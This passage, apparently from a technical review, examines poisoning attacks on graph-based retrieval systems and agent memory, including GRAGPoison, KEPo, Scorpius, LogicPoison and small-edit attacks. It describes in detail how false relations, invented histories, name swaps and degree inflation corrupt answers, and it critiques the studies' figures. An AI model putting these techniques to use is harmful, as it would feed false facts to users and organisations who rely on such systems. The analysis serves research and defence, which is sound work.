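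Llama's text was less effective than GPT-4o's in three of the four subjects. GRAGPoison's success rate dropped to 58.7% on geography, mainly because Llama more often misidentified the entities and relations behind a question. On cyber-security, the success rate was 96.9%, slightly higher than with GPT-4o. A weak model can therefore be enough for the attack when the relations are easy to infer.

In the main tests, the attacker had to infer the relevant relations from the questions. Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the part of the graph behind each question. With GPT-4o writing the text, that attacker succeeded only 2 to 8 percentage points more often. Keeping the graph secret would therefore have offered little protection in these tests, but a language model can guess public facts much more easily than a private company's suppliers. An outsider who didn't know that Harlow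 supplied Denby could hardly write a convincing notice that Harlow had lost the contract.

The test graphs were also small. Each had fewer than 3,000 entities and 1,700 relations, whereas a large organisation's documents could yield far more. When Liang and colleagues built graphs from a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the MuSiQue documents, the attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 89.2%. The decline is slight, but a fourfold increase in documents is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a graph hundreds of times larger.

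An attacker can also plant a false relation through an AI agent's memory. *ShadowMerge* (2026) adapts GRAGPoison to agents that store their memories in a graph. The attacker cannot add files in this setting, so they write each planted text as an ordinary memory entry. One entry states the false relation, and up to three others support it.

### When is a wrong answer a successful attack?

GRAGPoison's main figures include every wrong answer to a targeted question, whatever the cause. Liang and colleagues do not report how often the system got those questions wrong before the attack. If it already missed 20% of them, an attack success rate of 76% would include some errors that the planted text did not cause.

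They report 100% "clean accuracy" on questions outside the attack. This figure comes from comparing key phrases in the answers before and after poisoning, so it shows that those answers did not change, but they could have been wrong both times.

How often the planted relation appeared in the system's responses is better evidence that the attack caused the errors, because ordinary mistakes would rarely produce the same relation an attacker had invented. When GPT-4o wrote the text, the relation appeared for 81.1% to 96.4% of the targeted questions. In one example, the system described Los Angeles as the most populous city in the United States, which contradicts something the model almost certainly learned in training.

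A response can include the planted relation and still be partly right. In a medical example, the unpoisoned system suggested drugs for polycystic ovary syndrome. After the attack, it first suggested drugs for Cushing's syndrome, the planted disease, and then listed other drugs for polycystic ovary syndrome, the correct disease.

Liang and colleagues also tested a version of GRAGPoison that aims for one particular wrong answer. They report success rates from 73.8% to 95.0%, close to those for the version that accepts any wrong answer. But the PoisonedRAG figures they use for comparison are identical in both tests, in all four subjects. It seems more likely that the researchers reused figures from the easier test than that every wrong answer PoisonedRAG caused happened to be the one the attacker wanted, so the comparison is hard to trust.

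*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) compared an attack through shared relations with one aimed at passage retrieval, using the same budget for planted text. Both disrupted about half of the answers. But the shared-relation attack made the system consistently give the attacker's chosen value for only 22 of 150 targets, compared with 33 for the simpler passage-retrieval attack.

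That result conflicts with the advantage Liang and colleagues found for shared relations. The researchers had specified the test in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a lucky comparison. The shared-relation attack did reach the model. In one part of the test, all 216 answers cited at least one planted passage, but only 17.6% gave the attacker's value. The subject may explain some of the difference, since a regulation often contains an exact number that the answering model can copy from the original text.

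### A false fact with an invented history

KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) extends the idea of a false update. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can query the system and add text to a source it may index, such as a public website. The attacker first asks the target question and uses the answer to learn which facts the system relies on. A language model then writes a short history that leads from those facts to the false claim.

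The history starts with a plausible earlier belief, moves to the fact the system currently accepts, and ends with the false claim as the latest development. It attributes the change to a source that sounds authoritative. In one example, the true guidelines recommend MRI scans and colonoscopy, among other methods, for diagnosing rectal cancer. The planted text mentions both, suggests that recent studies have exposed their limits, and presents PET scans as better.

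The attack relies heavily on the accurate parts of the story, which give the extractor familiar entities to link to the false claim. The claim then joins a well-connected part of the graph, whereas an isolated statement about PET scans might create a small separate cluster that the search never selects. KEPo's false ending is also easy to mistake for progress, because medical advice changes as new studies appear.

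Chen and colleagues explain the advantage using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. They define it as p^(−1/n), where p is the probability of the text given the known facts and n is its length in tokens. For example, a false claim of 40 tokens with a probability of 10^−20 has a perplexity of about 3.2. If the attacker adds a 40-token lead-in that is equally improbable but makes the claim almost certain to follow, the perplexity of the whole text drops to about 1.8.

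In that example, the text becomes less surprising per token only because it is longer. The researchers also assume that the lead-in is more probable than the bare claim, which would reduce the perplexity further. But they derive this result mathematically without measuring it, and the graph systems rank material by similarity and connections, not perplexity. The argument therefore only weakly explains why KEPo's text reaches the answer.

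On questions about lesser-known novels, the KEPo attack succeeded 63.3% of the time against LightRAG's local search. Removing its two connecting passages, one before the true fact and one after, lowered the success rate to 36.6%. Removing either passage alone lowered it to about 46%. Some of the drop may come from the shorter text, because the attack generally worked better as its text grew towards 100 words.

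Chen and colleagues compared KEPo with PoisonedRAG and their own re-implementation of GRAGPoison. The table gives average success rates across MuSiQue, the questions about novels, and the questions about cancer guidelines. An attack counted as successful only if the answer supported the attacker's chosen claim.

| System and search | PoisonedRAG (%) | GRAGPoison (%) | KEPo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
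| nano-GraphRAG, global | 10.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| nano-GraphRAG, local | 40.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 61.7 |
| Plain passage search | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

KEPo was clearly the strongest of these attacks on the graph systems, but it worked best against plain passage search. Its success rates were somewhat lower on the stricter measure, which counts only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. In nano-GraphRAG's local search, its average was 63.1% on this measure, compared with 72.2% for all questions.

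Global search proved harder to poison, probably because one planted text is only a small part of the material behind a community report. But to save money, the researchers used nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version that selects a few top-ranked reports, whereas Microsoft's global search goes through all of them. A poisoned report that nano-GraphRAG left out might therefore reach the answering model in Microsoft's system, where it would also compete with a larger number of accurate reports.

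In this comparison, GRAGPoison with nano-GraphRAG's local search succeeded on 80.2% of the MuSiQue questions but only 28.7% of those about cancer guidelines. Liang and colleagues had built their questions around two connected edges, which suits an attack on a single relation. The cancer questions often require a broader summary, such as all the main methods of diagnosis, so changing one relation may not change much of the answer.

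Chen and colleagues may also have weakened GRAGPoison by using only one planted text per target, whereas the original used several passages for each false relation. CorruptRAG, which was designed for ordinary passage search, did about as well with one text per target, averaging 54.1% in nano-GraphRAG's local search against 53.8% for GRAGPoison. An attack may therefore not need a detailed model of the graph if its text is persuasive enough.

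KEPo's text rarely had to rank first in the search results for the attack to work. On the cancer questions with LightRAG's local search, the text ranked first only about 5% of the time, but it appeared in the top ten 69.1% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 57.4% of the questions. When the false history was retrieved, the answering model apparently based its answer on it more often than not.

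The answering model made little difference. On the questions about novels, KEPo's success rate in LightRAG's local search stayed between 62.9% and 64.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1-8B. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would respond. But even a better model cannot tell whether a supplier has really changed or a guideline has really been replaced if the retrieved text is its only evidence.

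KEPo can also attack several questions together by inventing relations between its planted texts. This added little to the success rate, most of which comes from the individual stories. The average rose from 72.2% to 73.1% in nano-GraphRAG's local search, and from 65.3% to 67.0% in LightRAG's.

### Earlier attacks on medical and security graphs

The idea of poisoning a graph through its source documents predates these systems. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, studied graphs that researchers use to look for new treatments. Their attack, Scorpius, added a single fabricated abstract to a collection of 3,818,528 medical papers to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease.

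The resulting graph had 59,927 nodes for drugs, diseases and genes. An older extraction method, which did not use a large language model, found the names in each sentence and examined the grammatical path between them. If that path matched a known pattern, such as "treated with", the method added the corresponding relation. When papers suggested different relations for the same pair, the majority won. One abstract was therefore enough to add a relation between a pair that had none.

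A separate program then ranked drugs for each disease. It gave every node and relation a list of numbers and adjusted them so that known relations received high scores. In the simplest version, it scored a drug, a treatment relation and a disease by multiplying their three lists position by position and adding the results. A planted relation changes the numbers during training, which can raise the drug's score for the target disease.

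Yang and colleagues first tested the ranking program. When they inserted one false link directly between a drug and a disease, the share of drugs ranked in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. To test the extractors, they swapped the names of unrelated drugs and diseases into real abstracts, and at least 30% of the pairs produced a false relation. At least 20% still produced one when 60% of the words were replaced at random, so the extractors could find a relation in text that barely made sense.

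Scorpius exploits both weaknesses. To promote a drug for a disease, it looks for a missing link that would raise the drug's ranking without seeming too suspicious. This may not be the direct link between the drug and the disease. ChatGPT writes an abstract asserting that link, and a smaller biomedical model rewrites it to read naturally while keeping the relation detectable by the extractor. Adding one such abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of drug–disease pairs.

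Scorpius needed only one abstract among nearly four million, which makes its result look more alarming than those of GRAGPoison and KEPo. But its task was easier in one respect, because it added a relation where the graph had none, while the later attacks usually had to displace a true one. It also changed a mathematical ranking, so there was no answering model that could have rejected the abstract's claim. A scientist would presumably investigate further before acting on the ranking.

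The main test pairs came from the 80 drugs that appear most often in the medical literature. Rare and new drugs were even easier to promote, probably because they have fewer genuine links to offset a false one. Larger graphs with more types of node were harder to poison. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles, and preprints are also much easier for an attacker to publish.

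When Yang and colleagues strictly filtered out suspicious links, the effect was weaker, but the filter also removed many real links. This is a particular problem in drug discovery, where an unusual link may be what a researcher hopes to find.

Ranade and colleagues tried a similar attack in 2021 using GPT-2, an early language model. According to the survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), they trained it further on security blogs, vulnerability databases and reports about hacking groups. They then used it to write fake threat reports and poison a system that extracts knowledge from genuine ones. Security teams are a natural target for this kind of attack because they routinely collect reports from outside their organisations.

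The survey also mentions an incident outside the laboratory, in which McAfee's threat researchers reported the poisoning of VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files. The survey does not describe this as an attack on a knowledge graph. The experiments with GRAGPoison, KEPo and Scorpius all used systems that the researchers had set up themselves, so the success rates do not measure how often people attempt such attacks on working systems, or how often an operator notices the planted document before it enters the graph.

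## How can small edits to trusted text damage the graph?

Someone who edits a trusted document can replace a true statement with a false one. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who can change a few words in a trusted source, such as a Wikipedia article, but cannot add documents. They know roughly how graph-based retrieval works but cannot see the finished graph or alter the language model.

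The researchers designed a targeted attack, which changes the answers to chosen questions, and a universal attack, which damages the whole graph so that the system does worse on all kinds of questions.

### Rewriting the passages about one entity

The targeted attack starts from a question and uses a language model to pick out the entity that the question is about. In Microsoft GraphRAG, that entity belongs to one or more communities, each with its own report. Wen and colleagues look for a community where the entity is well connected and the report is short, so that a small change affects much of what the answering model reads. They give each community a score of

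(1 + D) × (1 + C) / log(1 + L)

where D measures the entity's edges within the community, C measures how often the entity lies on the shortest path between two other nodes, and L is the length of the report. The preference for short reports is mild because L enters only through a logarithm. Doubling a report from 500 to 1,000 words lowers the score by about 10%.

Within the chosen community, the attack uses only the entity, its direct neighbours and the edges among them. It collects the text chunks from which these nodes and edges were extracted, then ranks them by how central their entities are, how closely the text matches the question, and how emotional the wording is. GPT-4o rewrites the top few chunks to change their facts or tone. The altered chunks enter the graph when the operator next rebuilds it.

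This procedure needs information that the attacker supposedly lacks, because counting an entity's edges or measuring a community report requires a graph. An attacker could build a copy from the same public text, but extraction varies between runs, so its communities might differ from those in the operator's graph. Wen and colleagues did not measure how much this difference would weaken the attack.

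They tested it on *The Little Prince* and on two Wikipedia articles, one about the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and one about the Japanese asset price bubble. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions per document that each required information from several parts of the text, and people reviewed the questions. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs, and a language model judged whether each answer was the one the attacker wanted. The table also includes results for PoisonedRAG, which adds passages, and for a crude attack that inserts emotional words such as "excellent" whether or not they make sense.

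| Document | Targeted edits, success (%) | PoisonedRAG, success (%) | Emotional words, success (%) | Words changed by targeted edits, minimum | Words changed by targeted edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1 | 71.5 | 18.2 | 48 | 155 |
| Financial crisis | 89.5 | 68.9 | 14.3 | 76 | 325 |
| Japanese bubble | 91.2 | 70.8 | 15.8 | 113 | 334 |

Rewriting only the top-ranked chunk succeeded 55.8% of the time, rewriting two succeeded 81.3% of the time, and rewriting three succeeded 91.2% of the time. Rewriting more than three added little. Wen and colleagues ranked the chunks by combining the entities' centrality, the match to the question, and the emotional tone. Success fell to 65.3% when they used only centrality, 58.2% with only the match to the question, and 51.7% with only emotional tone. The exact balance mattered much less, since equal weights still gave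 89.8%.

The 93.1% success rate that Wen and colleagues report covers all the questions about *The Little Prince*, with edits that averaged 155 words. Their introduction presents this rate together with 48 changed words, but that was the smallest edit, and they don't give a success rate for edits that small.

The averages also seem to be per targeted question. If so, an attacker would have to change far more text to corrupt all the answers in the test, unless the same rewritten passages worked for several questions.

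The test also favored the attacker because each graph came from a single document. When GPT-4o rewrote the passage that stated a fact, usually no other source stated it correctly. In a company's collection, a contract, an invoice and a trade newsletter might all name Harlow Castings as Denby's supplier. An attacker who could edit only one of them would leave the true edge in place, and the false edge would compete with it, as it does when someone adds a document.

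### Making one thing look like several

The universal attack targets words that refer to something named elsewhere, such as "it", "the company" or a shortened name. GPT-4o finds these references in each chunk and proposes natural-sounding rewrites that make them vaguer. The attack keeps the rewrite with the highest score, which depends largely on how much the extracted entities and relations change. The attack doesn't need the finished graph, because GPT-4o can extract entities and relations from each chunk separately.

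In the purchasing memo, "the company" (Denby Motors) plans to move half of its orders to Orrin Metals. If an editor changed "the company" to "the group", a person would still take it to mean Denby, but the extractor might create a node called "the group" and attach the planned orders to it.

Denby's record is now split between two nodes. When someone asks which firms a fire at Orrin would affect, a search from Orrin finds "the group" and misses Denby. The extractor might instead skip the vague phrase, leaving the graph with no edge for the planned orders. Either way, the edit has removed a true edge from Denby without adding an obviously false statement to the memo.

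*Data Overdose?* (2025) proposes a way to reconnect graphs that split into separate clusters because names don't match. A language model receives the two largest clusters and the source text, then infers a relation between the clusters. The process repeats until the whole graph is connected. This might reconnect Denby to Orrin, but the new edge would be a guess, and the process also joins unrelated clusters.

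Small edits more likely damage the graph by breaking references within a chunk, where the model has to replace "the company" with a name before the pipeline can match it with anything. Wen and colleagues instead attribute the damage to broken references between chunks, which they believe the system uses to decide which mentions share a node. But Microsoft GraphRAG extracts from each chunk separately, so it cannot connect a pronoun in one chunk to a name in another.

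In tests, the universal attack changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in Wikipedia's article about the Russo-Ukrainian War. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the two documents, though its introduction links the fall on Microsoft GraphRAG to the 60-word edit.

The graphs changed even more than the answers. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard similarity between the edges of the original and edited graphs. The counts of shared edges are calculated from the retention rates that Wen and colleagues report.

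| System and document | Words changed | Nodes before → after | Edges before → after | Edges in both graphs | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, war article | 60 | 347 → 327 | 379 → 390 | 105 | 0.16 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 32 | 104 → 97 | 119 → 121 | 42 | 0.21 |
| LightRAG, war article | 60 | 436 → 405 | 388 → 378 | 56 | 0.08 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 32 | 163 → 131 | 175 → 167 | 41 | 0.14 |

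On the war article, LightRAG kept only 56 of its original 388 edges but gained 322 new ones, so the total barely changed. An operator who monitored only the size of the graph would probably not notice anything unusual.

### How much of the change came from the edits?

The paper does not report a second extraction of the unedited text. Without one, readers cannot tell how many of those 332 edges would have disappeared anyway when the system rebuilt the graph.

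Ordinary variation between runs could account for a large part of the change. When Lairgi and colleagues repeated runs on unedited news paragraphs, the results overlapped by only about 0.21, the same as Microsoft GraphRAG's edge overlap on the edited *Little Prince*. Their runs on single-fact sentences overlapped by about 0.55. The comparison is rough, because differing dates could also lower the scores of these repeated runs. The edits did serious damage to the graph if Wen and colleagues' system normally had an overlap near 0.55, but they may have done hardly any on *The Little Prince* if its normal overlap was near 0.21.

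The small number of changed words is another reason to suspect ordinary variation. On the war article, LightRAG lost more than five edges for every changed word, although the average node in the original graph had fewer than two. Changing a single word can remove that many edges if it affects a well-connected node, and a long article about a war probably has several such nodes. But it would be surprising if most of the 60 changed words had such a large effect.

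Low overlap between two graphs doesn't necessarily mean that one is worse. Suppose a graph has ten edges, four of them connected to the node "Harlow Castings", and a rebuild changes that node's name to "Harlow Castings Ltd". Comparing the edges by name gives six shared edges out of 14 distinct ones, an overlap of 0.43, even though both graphs contain the same facts.

Extraction quality can stay fairly steady between runs. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025), researchers ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 twice on one paper and had GPT-4.1 score the results for accuracy, comprehensiveness and relevance. Scores differed between runs by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.043 for Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers considered minor. This suggests that changes in the answers are a better measure of harm than changes in the list of edges, though one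 paper is very little evidence and these models are much newer than the GPT-4o-mini that Wen and colleagues used to build their graphs.

A better experiment would be to build several graphs from the original text and several from the edited text, then compare the overlap within each group with the overlap between them. Researchers could also keep the stored extraction for every unedited chunk and rerun only the edited ones. Amirmoshiri and colleagues' pipeline is well suited to this because it makes no language-model calls after entity extraction, so the same extraction output always produces the same graph. They recommend either using a model service with a fixed random seed or checking every extraction against the source text before relying on such a graph in regulated work.

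The fall in accuracy is more convincing. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests the test had 20 questions. If so, Microsoft GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10, and LightRAG from 18 to 9. If the edits had no effect and each answer varied independently between builds, the chance of a drop of nine would be about 2% at most. But the answers aren't fully independent, since one badly extracted chunk can spoil several of them.

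Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced words with synonyms, without regard to what the words referred to, and rebuilt the graphs. Accuracy was 85% on both systems. If the test had 20 questions, that is a loss of two on Microsoft GraphRAG and one on LightRAG. So rebuilding a graph after minor edits doesn't normally ruin half the answers. Wen and colleagues don't report how many words they changed in the control, so it isn't certain that the universal attack did more damage per word, but it clearly did more damage overall.

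The targeted results are also reasonably reliable. For *The Little Prince*, 93.1% matches 27 successes in 29 questions. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 98%, but even 78% is high. The other two results are harder to explain because no whole number of successes out of 20 to 30 questions gives 89.5% or 91.2%. They may be averages over repeated attacks, but the paper doesn't describe any.

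One of the paper's weaker claims is that the universal attack works by splitting entities into several nodes. If splitting were the main effect, the number of nodes should have risen, but it fell by between 6% and 20% in all four comparisons. Some entities may have split while a larger number disappeared, perhaps because the extractor made no node for a vague phrase. Wen and colleagues didn't count either outcome, and lost nodes and edges are at least as likely as splitting to explain the wrong answers.

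The formula for choosing rewrites adds to this doubt. Wen and colleagues write that it favours rewrites close in meaning to the original, but the printed version adds points for lower similarity, and this term has half of the total weight. The formula may be misprinted. If it isn't, it favoured edits that changed the meaning, and some of the wrong answers may have come from altered facts rather than vague references.

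The claim that the edits are a minute share of the text is also weak. Wen and colleagues give the length of *The Little Prince* as 94,496 words, but Greatest Literature lists it at about 15,500. The researchers probably counted characters instead of words, since a copy of the English text in the code repository of Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit, has about 97,000 characters.

If the counts of changed words are correct, the average targeted edit altered about 1% of the book, not the reported 0.16%, and the smallest altered 0.3%, not 0.05%. The universal attack's 32 words come to about 0.2%, not the reported 0.03%. The war article's reported length of 134,072 words may contain the same mistake. The edits are still short, and the detectors that Wen and colleagues tried missed most of them. But an attacker trying to do similar damage to a large collection would probably have to change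 several times as much text as the paper implies.

### Swapping one name for another

A vague reference may cause the extractor to miss an edge, but a wrong name can also cause it to create a false one. LogicPoison, an attack presented at the computational-linguistics conference ACL in 2026, replaces names in the text with others of the same type, such as one company with another. It targets hubs (the nodes with the most edges) and the entities that connect one step of a question to the next.

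Suppose the collection contains three sentences:

- "Harlow Castings supplies brake housings to Denby Motors."
- "Harlow Castings has its foundry in Walsall."
- "Orrin Metals has its foundry in Sheffield."

Someone asks which town Denby's brake housings come from. To answer, the system follows one edge from Denby to Harlow Castings and another from Harlow Castings to Walsall. An editor then replaces "Harlow Castings" with "Orrin Metals" in the first sentence and changes nothing else.

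| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Denby's supplier | Harlow Castings, supplies, Denby Motors | Orrin Metals, supplies, Denby Motors |
| Harlow's location | Harlow Castings, located in, Walsall | Harlow Castings, located in, Walsall |
| Orrin's location | Orrin Metals, located in, Sheffield | Orrin Metals, located in, Sheffield |
| Answer to the question | Walsall | Sheffield |

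The swap removed a true edge and created a false one, so the system now answers "Sheffield". Both locations are still correct, so anyone who checks where Orrin's foundry is will find the last step of the answer correct. The graph still has five nodes and the same number of edges. The false edge joins two companies by an ordinary relation, so neither the types nor the wording looks strange.

An attacker who replaces the supplier's name in the only sentence that gives it doesn't need to invent a history, as GRAGPoison does, because the edit removes the true claim. The attacker can also see the original sentence, and so has less to guess.

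Swaps at a hub spread the damage more widely. Suppose ten sentences each name a different customer of Harlow Castings. If an editor replaces Harlow's name in five of them with the names of other foundries, the graph will assign half of Harlow's customers to the wrong foundries. A question about who supplies any of those five will then return the wrong answer, and a question about which carmakers a strike at Harlow would affect will leave them out.

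An editor can even damage the graph without changing the number of edges at any node. If a text contains the sentences "Harlow supplies Denby" and "Orrin supplies Kestrel Cars", swapping the two suppliers removes two true edges and adds two false ones. Each company still has one supply relation, so comparing the number of edges at each node before and after the edit would not reveal the change.

The limits on the targeted attack also apply here. If a second document states that Harlow supplies Denby, the true edge survives and the answering model may receive both suppliers. A swapped name can also conflict with the rest of its document. A contract that names Orrin in one clause and Harlow everywhere else would probably puzzle a careful reader and might lead an extractor to produce both edges. An attacker can avoid this by changing every mention, but the extra edits are easier to spot when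 someone compares versions.

How effective a swap appears depends on what counts as success. A broken path often produces an incomplete answer or a refusal instead of the false name. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* therefore separates disruption, in which the correct value disappears from the answer, from strict success, in which the attacker's value also replaces it and the system does not refuse. The only figure for Wen and colleagues' universal attack is accuracy, which measures something close to disruption. An answer that leaves out Harlow is enough for an attacker who wants to make the system useless, but one who wants Denby's buyers to contact Orrin also needs the answer to name Orrin.

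Wrong answers may also be hard for users to recognise. In the same study, poisoning a collection of British building regulations with added text lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points among the questions that the system answered. The share of answers with a strongly assertive tone fell by only 4.3 points, so users could not have relied on tone to tell which answers were wrong.

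## Why does naming many things together make a node more influential?

An author can make a firm more prominent in a knowledge graph without writing anything false about it. Suppose a trade-fair programme lists Orrin Metals alongside 19 other exhibitors. The list is accurate and doesn't imply that Orrin does business with any of them, but in a co-mention graph the list gives Orrin 19 new neighbours. Several retrieval systems favour nodes with many neighbours.

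### How 20 names become 190 edges

If a chunk names m entities, a co-mention graph links each of them to the m − 1 others, creating up to m(m − 1)/2 edges in total. Twenty names yield up to 190 edges and 40 yield up to 780, so doubling the names roughly quadruples the edges.

A mention graph only links the chunk to each entity, so m names yield m edges, one per entity. An extractor that writes triples should add only the relations stated in the text, and the exhibitor list contains none, but the extractor may add some anyway. Microsoft's standard pipeline prompts the language model to describe the relationship between each pair of entities in a chunk, and Ma and colleagues found that extractors sometimes related two places just because one sentence named both.

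Suppose someone adds ten chunks, each naming Orrin and 19 firms that appear nowhere else in the collection. In the co-mention graph, Orrin gains 10 × 19 = 190 neighbours and the whole graph gains 10 × 190 = 1,900 edges. In the mention graph, Orrin gains ten edges and the whole graph gains 200.

Naming many things together adds neighbours to a node only when the names are new. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) defines a collection-wide co-occurrence graph as the set of unique pairs, so ten chunks naming the same 19 firms would give Orrin 19 neighbours instead of 190. Microsoft's pipeline also keeps one relationship per pair, according to Mintlify's *Knowledge Graphs*, and repetition adds to that relationship's weight.

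Shorter chunks help because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of names. A 1,200-token chunk that names 60 different entities creates up to 1,770 co-mention edges. The same text cut into 12 chunks with five names each creates at most 120. This is probably one reason Microsoft gets a better co-mention graph from chunks of 50 to 100 tokens. But a bare list of 20 short company names could still fit into 100 tokens.

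An attacker can also get the 190 edges from a triple extractor by stating a relation each time, for example by claiming that Orrin supplies each of the 19 firms. These claims are false, but they create only the edges the attacker wants, with none between the other firms.

Some graphs of triples also contain edges that do not come from any sentence. *HippoRAG* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of HippoRAG 2, links any two names whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.8. Its graph for MuSiQue had 107,448 distinct triples and either 145,990 or 191,636 similarity edges, depending on the embedding model. Twenty names that all resemble one another could create up to 190 such edges, even if each name appeared in a different document.

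### Ranking relations by degree

Microsoft's local search selects entities whose descriptions resemble the question, so a high degree doesn't help an entity get selected. Degree matters when the system then ranks the selected entities' relations. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the system puts relations between two selected entities ahead of those with only one selected endpoint, and orders each group by the degrees of the endpoints.

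Bertelsmann reads the code slightly differently. In this reading, the system adds up the two degrees for relations between two selected entities. For relations that lead to an outside entity, it first counts how many selected entities the outside entity is linked to, and uses the summed degrees only to break ties.

Suppose a question about Denby's brake housings leads the system to select Denby Motors, with 30 edges, Harlow Castings, with 12, and Orrin Metals, with three. The true relation between Harlow and Denby scores 12 + 30 = 42, and a false one between Orrin and Denby scores 3 + 30 = 33. If Orrin gains ten edges, the false relation scores 43 and ranks above the true one. Both scores include Denby's edges, so the attacker only has to give Orrin more edges than Harlow, however large the other hubs are.

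The order of the relations makes no difference if they all fit within the token limit. According to Bertelsmann, the answering model receives up to 12,000 tokens by default, of which 4,800 are for descriptions of entities and relations. In a small graph, both supply relations would probably fit. If Denby has hundreds of relations, the lowest-ranked ones drop out.

Bertelsmann also notes that an edge's weight doesn't affect this order by default, so repeating a claim many times raises its rank less than connecting the planted firm to many different names.

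Half of the 12,000 tokens go to source chunks, which leaves room for about five chunks of 1,200 tokens. The system first orders the chunks by how closely the entities they mention match the question. Among chunks that mention the same entity, it ranks those that produced more relations for the selected entities higher. A chunk full of claims about Orrin could therefore come before a memo that mentions Orrin once.

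Degree matters more in LightRAG. In the version Lee read, LightRAG sorts relations by the sum of their endpoints' degrees and uses weight only to break ties. It also sorts the retrieved entities by degree before cutting the list at a token limit, so a poorly connected entity can drop out. Lee presents this as a way to put the most influential information first. That is reasonable if the edges come from real relationships, but an edge from an exhibitor list raises a node's degree as much as one from a supply contract.

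### Expansion under a limit

Some systems instead collect everything within a few steps of a starting point, up to a maximum. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, built a mention graph of 2,785 nodes and 15,514 edges from 1,000 synthetic company documents. The search goes two steps out, follows at most ten branches and stops at 100 nodes. TrustGraph's *Settings* lets operators limit triples per entity, retrieved subgraph size and path length.

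Thornton's search treats all neighbours alike, so extra edges at a node increase how much the search can reach but don't affect the order. Once the ten-branch limit applies, though, the added neighbours can displace genuine ones. If Orrin has only ten neighbours, all genuine, the search can follow them all. If it gains 190 more and the system picks ten at random, an average of 0.5 genuine neighbours will be among those picked. If it gains only the ten from the mention graph, the average is five.

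A real database may return neighbours in a fixed order, which could protect the older ones or push them out. Thornton describes a similar attack that adds 20 chunks, each naming a target entity and a different neighbour, so that the search collects more material around the target.

### Random walks

HippoRAG and its successor rank nodes with a random walk. An imaginary walker moves from node to node, choosing an edge at random each time, and the nodes it visits most often rank highest. In a connected graph where edges run both ways and count equally, the walker's long-run share of time at a node is

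d / 2E

where d is the node's degree and E is the number of edges in the graph.

To see why, suppose every node already has this share. A neighbour with degree k holds k/2E and sends an equal part along each of its k edges, so each edge carries 1/2E. A node with d edges therefore receives d/2E, the share it started with.

The table applies this to a graph of 15,514 edges, the size of Thornton's, in which Orrin starts with ten edges. It shows how the same ten chunks affect different kinds of graph.

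| What the ten chunks add | New edges | Orrin's new degree | Orrin's share of the walk (%) | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0.032 | None |
| Mention edges | 200 | 20 | 0.064 | 2.0 times |
| Co-mention edges | 1,900 | 200 | 0.574 | 17.8 times |
| Triples, each linking Orrin to one firm | 190 | 200 | 0.637 | 19.8 times |

The triples raise Orrin's share slightly more than the co-mention edges do. Most of the 1,900 co-mention edges connect the other firms to each other, so the walker spends part of its time moving among those firms.

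These figures exaggerate what an attacker would achieve against HippoRAG, which uses personalised PageRank. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes this as a walk with regular restarts from a chosen starting node. In HippoRAG, the walk starts from the entities in the question and has a 50% chance of restarting at each step. It therefore takes three steps without a restart only one time in eight, and rarely gets far from those entities.

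With restarts, new firms linked only to Orrin and each other do little to raise Orrin's rank. The chance that a walker at Denby moves to Orrin depends on how many edges Denby has, not on how many Orrin has. The walker can reach the new firms only through Orrin, so they don't bring it in from elsewhere in the graph. They mainly divert the walker when it leaves Orrin. Each of Orrin's ten genuine neighbours used to receive a tenth of those departures and now receives one in 200.

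An attacker would have to link Orrin to entities near the question, such as Denby's other suppliers, to raise its rank. Genuine hubs often have such links already, because a node like "United States" is connected to many topics. *Breaking the Static Graph* (Lau, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten entities that HippoRAG 2 ranked highest for each of 100 MuSiQue questions. The best-connected 1% of nodes received 45.7% of the probability. Some of that may be appropriate, since a question about the United States should lead to that node.

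HippoRAG also favors long lists when it ranks passages. It adds up the probabilities of the entities a passage names, counting every mention. A passage that names Denby, Harlow, Orrin and 17 of their partners therefore gets the sum of 20 probabilities, and the published formula doesn't correct for length. An attacker could exploit this without changing the degree of any node.

*NodeRAG* (2025) stops the walk early so that it doesn't spread to distant parts of the graph. This limits the influence of faraway hubs, but not of a hub next to the starting point.

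### Did degree make GRAGPoison work?

The best experimental evidence comes from the supporting relations that GRAGPoison adds around its false one. For example, if the false relation makes Orrin Denby's supplier, the attack creates several supporting entities and links each to both firms. This raises Orrin's degree. Being linked to Denby makes the supporting entities more likely to match the question too, which helps the report on their community reach the answering model.

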